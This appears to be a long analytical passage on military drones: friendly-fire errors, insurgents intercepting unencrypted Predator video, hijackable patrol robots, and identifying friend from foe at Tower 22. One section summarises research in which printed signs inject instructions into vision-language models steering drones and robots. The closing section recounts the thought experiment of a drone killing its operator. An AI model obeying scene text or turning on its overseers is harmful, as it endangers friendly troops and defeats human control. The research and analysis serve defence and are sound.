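The obvious remedy for the error at Sangin is position sharing, in which each soldier or vehicle carries a satellite receiver and transmits its location to a common map. The map would have shown the pilot that friendly troops were in the poppy field. But in 2011 American forces mostly carried these trackers on vehicles, and the seven men had left theirs on the road. A tracker on each man would probably have saved Smith and Rast, if its battery and radio link had worked.

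If the map had instead relied on the lieutenant's reports, it would have repeated his mistake faster, showing the platoon beside the road and an empty field to the west on every screen. Software that compared the video with this map would have marked three armed strangers within a second, and people tend to trust a symbol on a map more than a lieutenant on the radio. Position sharing also does not protect civilians, who carry no trackers. At Uruzgan, a perfect map of friendly forces would have shown three unknown vehicles, which is what the crew already thought it saw.

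A program that measured the direction of gunfire from the flashes in the video might have done better. The direction was visible to the analyst and, on replay, to the pilot. The program's measurement would at least not have depended on where the enemy was supposed to be.

### Would a machine have held its fire?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose views Hilliker discussed, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. His best-known reason, which Hilliker also gives, is that a robot does not have to protect itself and so can wait. He also expected robots to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe.

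Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, replied in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that distinguishing fighters from civilians depends on understanding people's intentions. It imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier can understand her fear and their game, but a robot might detect one person running at it and two people with guns.

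The two cases count against Arkin's first reason. The Predator crews were in Nevada, some 11,000 kilometres away, so they were already in the position Arkin describes, with no need to defend themselves. This did not make them cautious, because they wanted to protect other people. Removing the operator from danger therefore does not resolve Montgomery's dilemma between self-defence and sparing non-combatants as long as there are friendly troops on the ground. An army using armed robots would also have to set how much risk its troops should bear before a robot fires. A cautious setting would protect travellers like those at Uruzgan, but it could leave a patrol without help in a real ambush.

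His point about scenario fulfilment is much stronger. It describes Uruzgan almost exactly, and a program that applied fixed tests for distance, direction and weapons would not have treated a prayer as evidence of guilt. But somebody has to choose those tests. If engineers had trained the software on old footage labelled by crews, it would have applied the terms "tactical movement" and "military-age male" as those crews did. The crews' assumptions would then be built into the program, where they would be harder to notice and every drone would share them.

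Human Rights Watch is right that intent mattered at Uruzgan. The travellers probably posted lookouts at stops because they feared the Taliban, and only someone who understood that fear would see lookouts as a sign of innocence. But the people involved did not understand it. Even the Afghan troops at Khod, who knew the area, told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with lights on and that the vehicles must be reinforcements. The analysts and Cowan understood less but came closer to the truth. They relied mainly on the vehicles' distance and direction and the visible weapons, all of which a machine could in principle measure.

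In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller similarly argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Uruzgan and Sangin support his description of people but not his prediction, because a bad human decision does not show that a machine would have made a good one. At Sangin, a machine with the same incorrect positions and permission to attack unknown people who were firing would have met every condition for launching the missile.

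Arkin better explains why the Uruzgan team went wrong, but the critics are right that aerial video often does not contain enough information to identify the people in it. The officers at Kandahar had agreed on a plan to stop the vehicles and question the people in them, which would have resolved the doubt better than any reading of the video by a person or a machine.

### Telling fighters from civilians

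A 2013 study by the military analyst Larry Lewis, which Gregory cites in Geographical Imaginations, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft, even though drones can circle for hours. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching for longer makes a strike safe.

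The self-targeting drones reported from Ukraine in 2026 provide little evidence about whether software can do better, because nobody used them to make this distinction. Recognising a propane tank or a man with a rifle is a different task from deciding whether the man is a fighter.

Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza, is a closer comparison, although it analyzed intelligence data rather than live video and did not fire weapons. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a sample check had found about one in ten to be wrong, a rate that would mean some 3,700 errors across the list. They also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking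 intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, the human check relied mainly on much the same category that McHale had wanted to abolish after Uruzgan.

Rules for people have measurably reduced harm to civilians. In July 2009 McChrystal restricted air strikes that were likely to harm civilians, and he questioned his commanders closely after each mistake. According to figures in Geographical Imaginations, US and allied forces caused 28 per cent fewer civilian casualties over the next twelve months, and deaths from air strikes fell by more than 33 per cent. Other changes in the war may explain part of the fall. The Uruzgan strike happened under the new rules, in February 2010.

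## Insurgents' interception of drone video in Iraq, and the risk of hijacked robots

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones. They found more recordings on other militants' laptops the following July. The drones broadcast their pictures without encryption, and a $25.95 computer program could capture them. No evidence has emerged that the militants took control of an aircraft, but they were receiving the same pictures as the American troops. The earlier mistakes at Uruzgan and Sangin had involved no enemy interference.

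### What the militants could see

The Wall Street Journal first reported the interception on 17 December 2009. *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, a summary in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the two dates above. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) dates the first evidence to July 2009, which seems to overlook the earlier laptop. It also quotes an unnamed source who said the military had found "days and days and hours and hours of proof".

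The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* explains that the militants had only received a broadcast, though headlines called this hacking. People in Baghdad used the same program to watch European football without paying. The program could not send anything to a drone, and the pilots' commands travelled over a separate, encrypted channel.

It is unclear how much the pictures helped the militants. According to wjw's blog post *Drones* (2009), an officer told the Army Times that one militia, Kata'ib Hezbollah, sometimes "seemed to have better early warning" of American actions. That was only the officer's impression. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Intercepting Predator Video*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that someone who sees random pictures without context learns little. But a fighter who recognises his own street in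 the picture knows enough to leave.

### Why nobody had encrypted the video

The Pentagon had known about the open link since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. That assumption was doubtful by 2005. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* describes a CIA report from that year, which concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had probably watched American drone video before the 2003 invasion. In 2002, a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby had come across a NATO feed.

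The Predator's video went unencrypted partly because of cost and timing. The drone used its maker's own communications technology, so standard encryption equipment did not fit easily, and adding it would have delayed the drone and raised its price. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggests that a video encryptor of the mid-1990s might also have added significant weight. By the time encryption became easy, the military owned many ground stations built for unencrypted video.

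The harder problem was distributing the keys, the secret numbers that turn an encrypted signal back into pictures. The pilots worked at fixed bases in the United States, where keys are easy to guard, but the video went to soldiers of several nations, with different security clearances, on many kinds of field terminal. Someone would have had to deliver keys to every terminal, replace them regularly and respond whenever a terminal went missing. Schneier feared that troops would lose the picture because a key had not arrived, and he concluded that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". Uruzgan, where the ground commander had no video, is an example of the harm that can result when troops lack the picture.

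Bellovin saw the same trade-off but thought the balance depended on how easily an enemy could intercept the signal, and that this had changed since 1995. He also disagreed that a weak, direct signal is safe. In flat country, a drone at 1,500 metres is in line of sight of everyone within almost 140 kilometres, and a good antenna makes up for low power. Bellovin's view is more convincing, partly because Schneier himself described a compromise. Commercial-grade encryption, with simpler rules for handing out keys, would have stopped a militant with a $26 program even if it could not stop Russian intelligence.

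The Air Force had begun encrypting its drones' video feeds by the end of 2009 but did not expect to finish until 2014, according to Route Fifty's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009). In 2012, *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* cited a Wired report that more than half of the Predators and Reapers, the Predator's larger successors, were still sending unencrypted video.

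### Five kinds of interference

Watching the video feed from a remotely operated or autonomous weapon is the least harmful way an enemy can interfere with it. The other four ways differ considerably in difficulty and in whether they can turn the weapon on its own side.

| What the enemy does | Skill and access | Can it direct force at friendly troops? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the video | Little skill if the link is open; a receiver within range | Not through the weapon, but insurgents can use what they see to plan an attack |
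| Jams the link | Modest skill; a transmitter close or strong enough to drown out the signal | Rarely, though a badly designed robot may keep moving or firing |
| Sends false position signals | More skill and better equipment, within range of the navigation receiver | Yes, if the weapon aims by coordinates or uses a map to avoid friendly positions |
| Feeds it misleading images or instructions | Very little for a printed sign in view of the camera; much more for altering video on the link | Yes, if the software or the operator believes them |
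| Takes command | Very high if the robot checks who is sending orders; much lower if it does not | Yes, most directly, if the same link controls the gun |

False signals can mislead a satellite navigation receiver because it calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals and can accept imitations. If a sentry robot's software placed it 200 metres from its true position, it would also misplace its no-fire sectors. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate. Iran claimed in 2011 that it had captured an American stealth drone by misleading its navigation, but US officials blamed a malfunction, and the dispute remains unresolved.

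Years before the laptops turned up, some American officers feared that Russia or China would alter drone video to show a commander an empty landscape while tanks approached his post, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*. More senior officers, preoccupied with roadside bombs, largely dismissed the concern. Video altered to show insurgents in place of an allied patrol would be more dangerous to friendly troops, because an operator might fire on the patrol. Nothing suggests that the Iraqi militants tried either deception.

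### A patrol robot that did not check its orders

To take command of a drone or robot, an enemy must get past whatever protects its control link. The Predator's link was encrypted, but according to Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the link of a widely sold patrol robot was not.

The US Air Force has used the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics, to patrol the edges of bases. In October 2025, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) described three flaws that outside researchers had found in one version of the robot's software. The most serious scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The robot neither encrypted its communications nor verified who was sending commands, so an intruder could pose as the operator's tablet and gain full control. In July 2026, a second INCIBE notice with the same title (2026) added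 three flaws in the robot's control app. One allowed an intruder on the local network to disconnect the real operator and keep him from regaining control. Another exposed the emergency stop, cameras and movement controls to intruders. Neither notice reported a fix or any use of the flaws in a real attack.

Armies have also put guns on this model. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), a Military.com article, reports that the US Army tested a Vision 60 with a rifle on a rotating turret in Saudi Arabia, as a defence against drones. The notices do not show that anyone could have hijacked that robot, because the Army may have used different software and may have protected the gun separately, as on SWORDS. But even with that protection, an intruder who controls only the legs can still walk the robot out of position or turn its body, and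 with it the gun, towards the troops beside it.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) draws on 130 publications to survey the security of four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots its own key, whereas robots from the Chinese company Unitree have had weaknesses in credentials shared across the whole fleet. Researchers demonstrated an attack that could spread from one robot to the next. If robots share a credential, an enemy who captures one may learn how to command them all. The survey's evidence is thin in places, because only 15 of its sources were peer-reviewed work with tests on four-legged robots, and much of the rest concerned cars, drones or factory machines.

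### Signs that mislead a robot

An enemy may be able to hijack a robot without using its control link if the robot acts on writing in its surroundings. Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which is software that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Such a model can wrongly treat writing in front of the camera as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL. They assumed an attacker who could put a sign in view but could not touch the robot or its software. A search program chose the signs' wording and appearance, and each sign had to work on many different images. With GPT-4o, the signs produced the answer the attacker wanted in 73 per cent of attempts for a drone choosing an emergency landing site, 82 per cent for a self-driving car and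 92 per cent for a drone searching for a particular vehicle. Without signs, the rates for the two drone tasks were zero.

In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on a clear roof until a sign was added to another roof, which was covered in debris. It then went to the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs. The researchers also printed signs for a test in which a small robot vehicle had an obstacle in its path. GPT-4o wrongly directed the vehicle forward about 4 per cent of the time without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 93 per cent with one beside it. InternVL's error rate rose from 17 per cent without a sign to 54 per cent with one on the obstacle and 42 per cent with one beside it. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but still directed the vehicle forward because of the sign.

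The vehicle search most resembles a military use. In one example, lettering on a civilian car led the system to report it as the police car it was searching for. An armed drone relying on the same kind of software could follow, and perhaps attack, an allied vehicle that an insurgent had marked.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, a Singapore team, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), found lower rates with simpler attacks. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed one of 20 misleading notes, or a harmless one, below the baskets and asked three models for a plan. Over 5,670 trials, the misleading notes worked 27.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. More detailed orders did not protect the models. The notes worked on Gemini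 41 per cent of the time when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21 per cent when the order was simple.

The Singapore study's trials rest on only 63 photographs. Each model answered the same question about each photograph ten times, at a setting that keeps its answers nearly constant, so the repeats add little evidence. The two studies' results probably differ because Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked, while the Singapore team wrote its notes by hand. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, and neither study involved a weapon. Better models will not necessarily be safer, since Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its superior ability to read text.

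### Defences and what they cost

Encryption stops an enemy from watching drone video, and modern chips have removed most of the added weight that worried the Predator's designers. Sharing the keys is still difficult, especially in a counter-insurgency, where the people who most need the video may be local police whom the foreign army does not fully trust. An informer among the police may pass on a key, but without one they may walk into an area where a drone crew believes there are no friendly forces. Encryption also doesn't prevent jamming or stop a sign in the street from misleading a robot.

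Authentication protects the commands. The operator's controller attaches to each command a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the robot ignores commands without a valid one. The code should also cover a counter or the time, so that the robot rejects old commands that an enemy has recorded and resent. The delay from checking commands can be small. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) cites a gateway that checks whether each command is permitted and takes no more than 5.1 milliseconds in 99 cases out of 100. A robot walking at 3 metres a second covers about 1.5 centimetres in that time. Sabouri warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs, and this check would take about a tenth of that time. But the gateway's designers have not tested it on a real robot or reported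 how well it resists attack. Allies who need to steer or stop the robot must also have keys, which gives an enemy more keys to steal.

A misleading sign gets past both defences because the camera and the operator are genuine. The Singapore team tried three remedies. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene blocked 75 to 100 per cent of attacks, depending on the model, and a second check of the plan blocked 85 to 100 per cent. Masking all text before the picture reached the model blocked every attack. But masking would also hide number plates and the word "ambulance" from a robot at a checkpoint.

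A different approach is to assume the model can be fooled and check each action it proposes. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a check that compares proposed actions with what the robot is authorised to do. It rejected every unauthorised action in a small live test, but its designers have not yet run it at full scale. Such a check is good at stopping a patrol robot from leaving its route, but it helps much less when the action is permitted and the target is wrong, as with the mislabelled car.

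Robots can also reject implausible inputs. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second receives a position 500 metres from the one it received a second earlier, its software can discard the new position and rely on motion sensors for a while. This adds some weight and calculation, and a strict test will sometimes reject a correct reading. Small errors are harder to catch, and at Sangin a mistake of about 200 yards was enough to kill two men. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) points out that earlier work has not systematically tested such defences against stronger attackers, including those who falsify a quantity that the system cannot predict independently. Sabouri reports that link protection is already in field use, while most defences for cameras and other sensors are still experimental.

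The usual last resort against jamming is to have the machine enter a safe state when valid commands stop arriving. A ground robot stops or a drone flies home, although choosing a safe state is harder for a weapon under attack. Anyone with a jammer can then put the machine out of action when it suits him, perhaps minutes before an assault. Designers can avoid this by letting the software continue without the link, as Ukrainian drones do on their final approach, but the operator then can't call off the attack if the machine makes a mistake.

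## The Tower 22 attack and telling friend from foe at a base, 2024

Before dawn on 28 January 2024, a drone sent by an Iranian-backed militia hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Nobody is known to have jammed or hijacked the base's equipment, and no American weapon, automated or otherwise, fired at the drone. Army investigators later said that the crew on duty was watching a friendly drone land and never worked out what the attacking drone was. Early reports had suggested that the crew mistook it for one of their own.

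Tower 22 is near the point where Jordan, Syria and Iraq meet, and it supported another US outpost at Tanf in Syria. The militias were attacking American forces over the war in Gaza, so this was not a counter-insurgency campaign in the usual sense. But irregular fighters with cheap drones can attack any patrol base in the same way, and soldiers at these bases now fly their own drones.

### Four minutes

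The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's report on the attack, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, although the Army withheld over half of it. Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received a warning that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the crew was tracking a US drone returning from a surveillance flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, while the base's powerful camera was still pointing at the friendly drone. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the 350 troops, most of them asleep, to take cover. The attacking drone exploded at 5:35 and injured more than 70 people, some of them seriously.

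The public explanation changed in the days after the attack. The day after it, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cited two unnamed officials who thought the crew might have mistaken the attacking drone for a friendly one and so made no effort to shoot it down. About a week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reported a new assessment that the drone had flown too low to be detected. They also reported that the base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems to disable one or disrupt its path. The crew therefore could not have shot the drone down even if they had recognised it.

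The investigators' findings contradict both accounts. The radar picked up an object, and nobody appears to have labelled it friendly. The crew said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. One of those may well have been the attacking drone. At an assumed speed of 150 kilometres an hour, it would have been about ten kilometres away when it appeared. The crew could not tell from the radar whether an object was a drone. The friendly drone mattered mainly as a distraction, and the militia may have timed its attack to coincide with the landing.

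Other failures involved leadership and fatigue and had little to do with identification. Attacks were most likely at night, yet an enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge then, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They were also exhausted from 12-hour shifts. The Army has since cut the night shift to eight hours, sent more leaders to the base and held more training.

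Investigators faulted the base's leaders for underestimating how likely an attack was. That seems a little harsh, because four months earlier Army Central, which oversees Army operations in the Middle East, had refused the base both a better radar and a system that could shoot down drones. Only one such air defence system was available, and units at home were relying on it to prepare for their own deployments. An airman who had served at Tower 22 in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was broken 80 per cent of the time he was there, though this doesn't establish whether it was working on the night of the attack.

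### A German frigate fires at an American drone

A month later the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* made the opposite error in the Red Sea, where the ship had just joined Aspides, a European Union operation to protect merchant ships from the Houthis. The crew decided to fire two long-range missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and both missed. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* dates the incident to 26 February, but *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a US official who said it happened on the 27th.

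The Reaper was flying with its transponder off, so it could not answer the ship's IFF query. The crew tried to identify it by other means and asked allied forces about it. Germany's defence ministry spokesman said communication with the allies "didn't work", according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone Over the Red Sea*. The article also reports that the German ship was outside the command and communications structure of the American-led operation in the same waters. The War Zone cites a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel that the drone was on a separate counter-terrorism mission.

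*"Hesse" on fire*, published in the German naval magazine marineforum, suggests two explanations for the failed query. The American office responsible may have lacked a clear picture of the airspace, or it may not have been meant to know about the drone because another agency was using it. The article adds that US ships in some operations do not share their radar picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence group of five English-speaking countries. Both explanations are plausible, but they are the editors' inferences.

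The drone survived because of a fault in one of the ship's radar systems, according to a briefing to the German parliament that marineforum quotes. The crew soon corrected the fault, and within about a day the *Hessen* had shot down two Houthi drones at close range.

If the engagement of the Reaper was "textbook", as the head of the German navy said, the standard procedure has a flaw. As DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) describes it, the crew detects an object, asks the allies whether it is theirs, and treats it as hostile if they say no or do not reply. The object is probably hostile if every ally with aircraft in the area says no, but when nobody replies, the crew has mainly learnt that the radio or the chain of command is not working. According to marineforum, the Reaper was flying past the *Hessen* rather than towards it, which counts against an attack on the ship, though the crew also had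 merchant ships to protect.

### Ukrainian soldiers with scissors

Some Ukrainian soldiers follow a simpler rule of destroying any drone they are unsure about. In May 2026 UNIAN, relaying Business Insider, described soldiers who shoot at any drone they see, jam every radio-controlled drone around them, or cut the cables of drones steered through optical fibre. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for this purpose. Soldiers cannot tell from a cable lying across a field whose drone it controls. These soldiers are fighting a regular army rather than insurgents, and the reports concern decisions made by soldiers, not by automated guns.

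Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and weapons, said that friendly fire and friendly jamming are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but he thought the losses were justified. If something looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away, he said, it may be better to shoot it down. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 100 metres in four seconds, which leaves no time to check with a neighbouring unit. The number of drones lost this way is unknown. Rozhkov's industry also sells the replacements, although the companies that spoke to Business Insider expected only limited growth from those sales. DevDroid, which makes ground robots, reported only minor accidents, perhaps because soldiers have longer to look at a slow machine on wheels or tracks.

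Russian troops apparently also shoot down their own drones, and have a financial motive to do so. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reports that anti-drone teams often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones, and that soldiers pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in making the Russian army look foolish, though it cites The Moscow Times, an independent Russian newspaper. The incentive is at least believable, since a payment for every wreck encourages soldiers to fire before identifying the drone.

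### Why reducing one error raises the other

Suppose software gives every radar track a score for how hostile it looks. A small, slow object that flies low toward the base and does not answer an IFF query gets a high score. So does a friendly drone with a dead transponder that is flying home by the shortest route. The commander must choose the score above which the weapon fires. A lower threshold stops more attackers, but it also means the weapon hits more of the friendly drones that resemble them.

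In an invented example, 1,000 tracks approach a base in a quiet week, and 10 of them are hostile. On a loose setting, the system detects 95 per cent of hostile tracks and flags 2 per cent of friendly ones as hostile. It engages 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 friendly ones on average, so about a third of its engagements are correct. On a strict setting, it detects 80 per cent of hostile tracks and flags 0.2 per cent of friendly ones as hostile. It engages 8 hostile tracks and about 2 friendly ones on average, and 2 attackers get through. The table also covers a week with a large raid, in which 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile.

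| Week | Setting | Hostile engaged | Hostile missed | Friendly engaged | Correct engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Loose | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Quiet | Strict | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Raid | Loose | 95 | 5 | 18 | 84% |
| Raid | Strict | 80 | 20 | 1.8 | 98% |

The price of loosening the setting is the number of extra friendly tracks engaged for each extra attacker stopped. In the quiet week it is

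(19.8 − 2.0) ÷ (9.5 − 8) ≈ 12

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which friendly aircraft are flying. If the friendly tracks are all small drones that cost $1,000 each, the base loses about $12,000 worth of them for each additional attacker it stops, which is very little to protect a building full of sleeping soldiers. But if one friendly track in a hundred is a crewed helicopter, the weapon would engage a helicopter about once every five weeks on the loose setting and about once a year on the strict setting. No army would tolerate the first rate, and even the second would make commanders want a separate safeguard for crewed aircraft.

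The level of threat matters just as much. In the week of the raid, the number of friendly tracks wrongly treated as hostile falls to about one for each extra attacker detected. This makes the loose setting much easier to justify, even though the detection rates are the same. Ukrainian soldiers under constant attack, with mostly cheap drones around them, have better reasons to shoot first than the crew of a ship that has just arrived in waters full of allied aircraft.

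An official told Horton and colleagues that the military had considered Tower 22 relatively safe because 99 per cent of the militias' attacks had been on bases in Iraq and Syria. That assessment was reasonable at first, but the warning at four in the morning should have changed it. The order to stay vigilant did not change how the crew was supposed to treat an unknown track. The crew might have done better with a standing rule that after such a warning somebody must identify every approaching object, even while a friendly drone is landing.

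A base can also set a much lower threshold for sounding the alarm than for firing, because waking 350 people needlessly is far less harmful than missing an attack that could kill them. At Tower 22, where no weapon could shoot the drone down, an alarm was the most valuable thing the crew could have provided, and four minutes would have been enough for many people to reach a bunker. But if every track flagged on the loose setting triggered an alarm, the quiet week would have about 29 alarms, or four a day, two-thirds of them false, and soldiers would soon stop responding.

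The percentages in the example are invented, and real ones would vary. Errors tend to cluster, because when the radio fails, every returning drone looks suspicious. An enemy who learns what the software treats as friendly can also imitate it.

### Making friendly drones easier to recognise

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, an army has to give the defenders information that distinguishes friendly drones from hostile ones.

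Flight corridors are the cheapest way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. Friendly drones return at an agreed time, by an agreed route and height, and the crew looks harder at anything that comes from elsewhere. Ukrainian operators do this informally when they message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight, according to UNIAN. But insurgents can watch the routine and send a drone in just behind a returning one, so that the crew looks at it less closely. Changing the route each day makes this harder, but then every guard post has to know the new route.

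Shared tracking lets defenders see friendly drones on a common map. Ukraine's online battle-management system, Delta, has a layer for tracking and managing the country's own drones. The U.S. Army's *Army contributes to DOW-wide augmentation of counter UAS capabilities* quotes an official who calls sharing counter-drone data between installations "critical". In Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons*, an Army official drew the lesson from Tower 22 that a base needs several layers of defence and that the systems have to work together.

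A shared map would probably have stopped the *Hessen* from firing, but only if the Americans had been willing to put the Reaper on it. Secret flights are the most likely to be left off such a map. In a counter-insurgency the local police may fly drones too, and a foreign army that shares its map with them has to worry that an informer will pass it on, as it does when it shares encryption keys.

IFF for small drones would help in the same way. Suppose working transponders let the system in the invented example rule out half of the friendly tracks it would otherwise flag. On the loose setting, it would then engage about 10 friendly tracks instead of 20 and still stop 9.5 attackers. But a transponder adds weight, drains the battery and may cost more than a cheap quadcopter. Soldiers also lose small drones constantly, so the enemy will capture some transponders, and the army has to be able to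 cancel their codes quickly. A drone that transmits is also easier for an enemy to find, which gives pilots a reason to switch the transponder off.

Human confirmation helps when the person has something to check the radar against, which the Patriot crews of 2003 mostly lacked. The camera at Tower 22 might have shown the crew what the object was, if someone had turned it round. Software could point a camera at every unidentified track and leave the judgement to a soldier. That would work when the soldier has about four minutes, but a Ukrainian infantryman may get only four seconds, which is too short.

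Some protection requires no identification. Horton and colleagues report that Ukrainians have hung nets and fences over vulnerable sites to catch drones or set them off early, and that concrete barriers between the housing units at Tower 22 softened the blast. The units were made of thin metal that could not withstand an explosion. Better shelter makes an attacking drone less deadly if the defences miss it, so a commander can set a stricter threshold for firing and shoot at fewer friendly aircraft.

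### Guns that fire only at drones

A drone controlled through an optical fibre has no radio link to jam, and jamming may do little against one that flies a programmed route. Jammers can also bring down friendly drones nearby. Armies are therefore buying guns that aim themselves. Allen Control Systems, an American company, makes Bullfrog, a machine gun whose software finds and tracks drones, and announced in July 2026 that the US Marine Corps had chosen it. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, US forces had tested and partly deployed the gun, and it had jammed during a test. The entry's machine-written summary classes this as an incident, but it describes no injury, and a jam stops a gun from firing. ThreatCluster's *Ukrainian Forces Face Drone Losses from Friendly Fire*, also a machine-written summary and so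 a weak source, describes Ukraine deploying similar turrets against fibre-optic drones.

A gun restricted to drones is much better suited to counter-insurgency than one that may fire at people, because it does not have to distinguish fighters from civilians. Software can impose the restriction, but the restriction then fails whenever the software mistakes something else for a drone. A mechanical limit is more dependable, because on flat ground a gun that cannot point lower than 10 degrees above the horizon cannot hit a person at the base's fence.

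However, that limit leaves the gun little time to stop a low-flying drone. A drone flying at 20 metres stays below the gun's lowest angle until it is about 113 metres away. If it is travelling at 40 metres a second, the gun has less than three seconds to hit it. Bullets that miss could also land in the next village. And the restriction does not protect friendly drones and helicopters, which fly in the part of the sky where the gun may fire.

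Such a gun is useful mostly because it aims better than people, who are bad at hitting something small and fast. A soldier can still make the decision to fire, selecting the target while it is a kilometre or two away and leaving the rest to the machine, which makes the gun a semi-autonomous weapon. This is hard to keep up in a raid, because if ten drones arrive within 20 seconds, the soldier has two seconds for each. Allen Control Systems calls Bullfrog autonomous, but as with the South Korean sentry gun, the risk to friendly drones will depend on which mode the Marines use.

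### The Pentagon's guidance of November 2026

The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, has been pressing the armed forces to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 5 November. It requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote. The memo came amid a surge of unauthorised drones over American military bases and other sensitive sites, rather than an insurgency.

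Legal reviews remain part of the process. Under the corrected memo, officials are to send completed reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser, not through the deputy general counsel named in the earlier version. The memo also no longer includes a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before weapons go into service. The Pentagon has not explained the changes, which may be purely administrative.

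Under this rule, Army Central's refusal to send Tower 22 an air defence system would have been recorded as a risk, and a more senior officer might have asked whether troops preparing in the United States needed the system more than a base near the Syrian border did. That would have been an improvement, although recording the risk would not have provided a second system if only one was available.

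As Vincent describes it, the memo requires an officer who refuses or delays a counter-drone weapon to report the risk, but does not require one who approves it to report how the base will recognise its own drones or how many of them it shoots down. Such a count would be easy to keep, and without it a commander cannot work out how much a loose setting harms his own side. The *Hessen* incident would have counted too, although both missiles missed.

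## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator, and experiments on escalation

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its own operator because the operator kept vetoing its targets. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and the colonel then said he had been describing a thought experiment. The imaginary drone's goal is badly specified, so it attacks people it has correctly identified as its own side. Such a failure is possible in principle, although this event did not happen. It differs from the failures at Tower 22 and on the *Hessen*, where the crews had trouble working out whose drone they were dealing with.

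### From a conference talk to a headline

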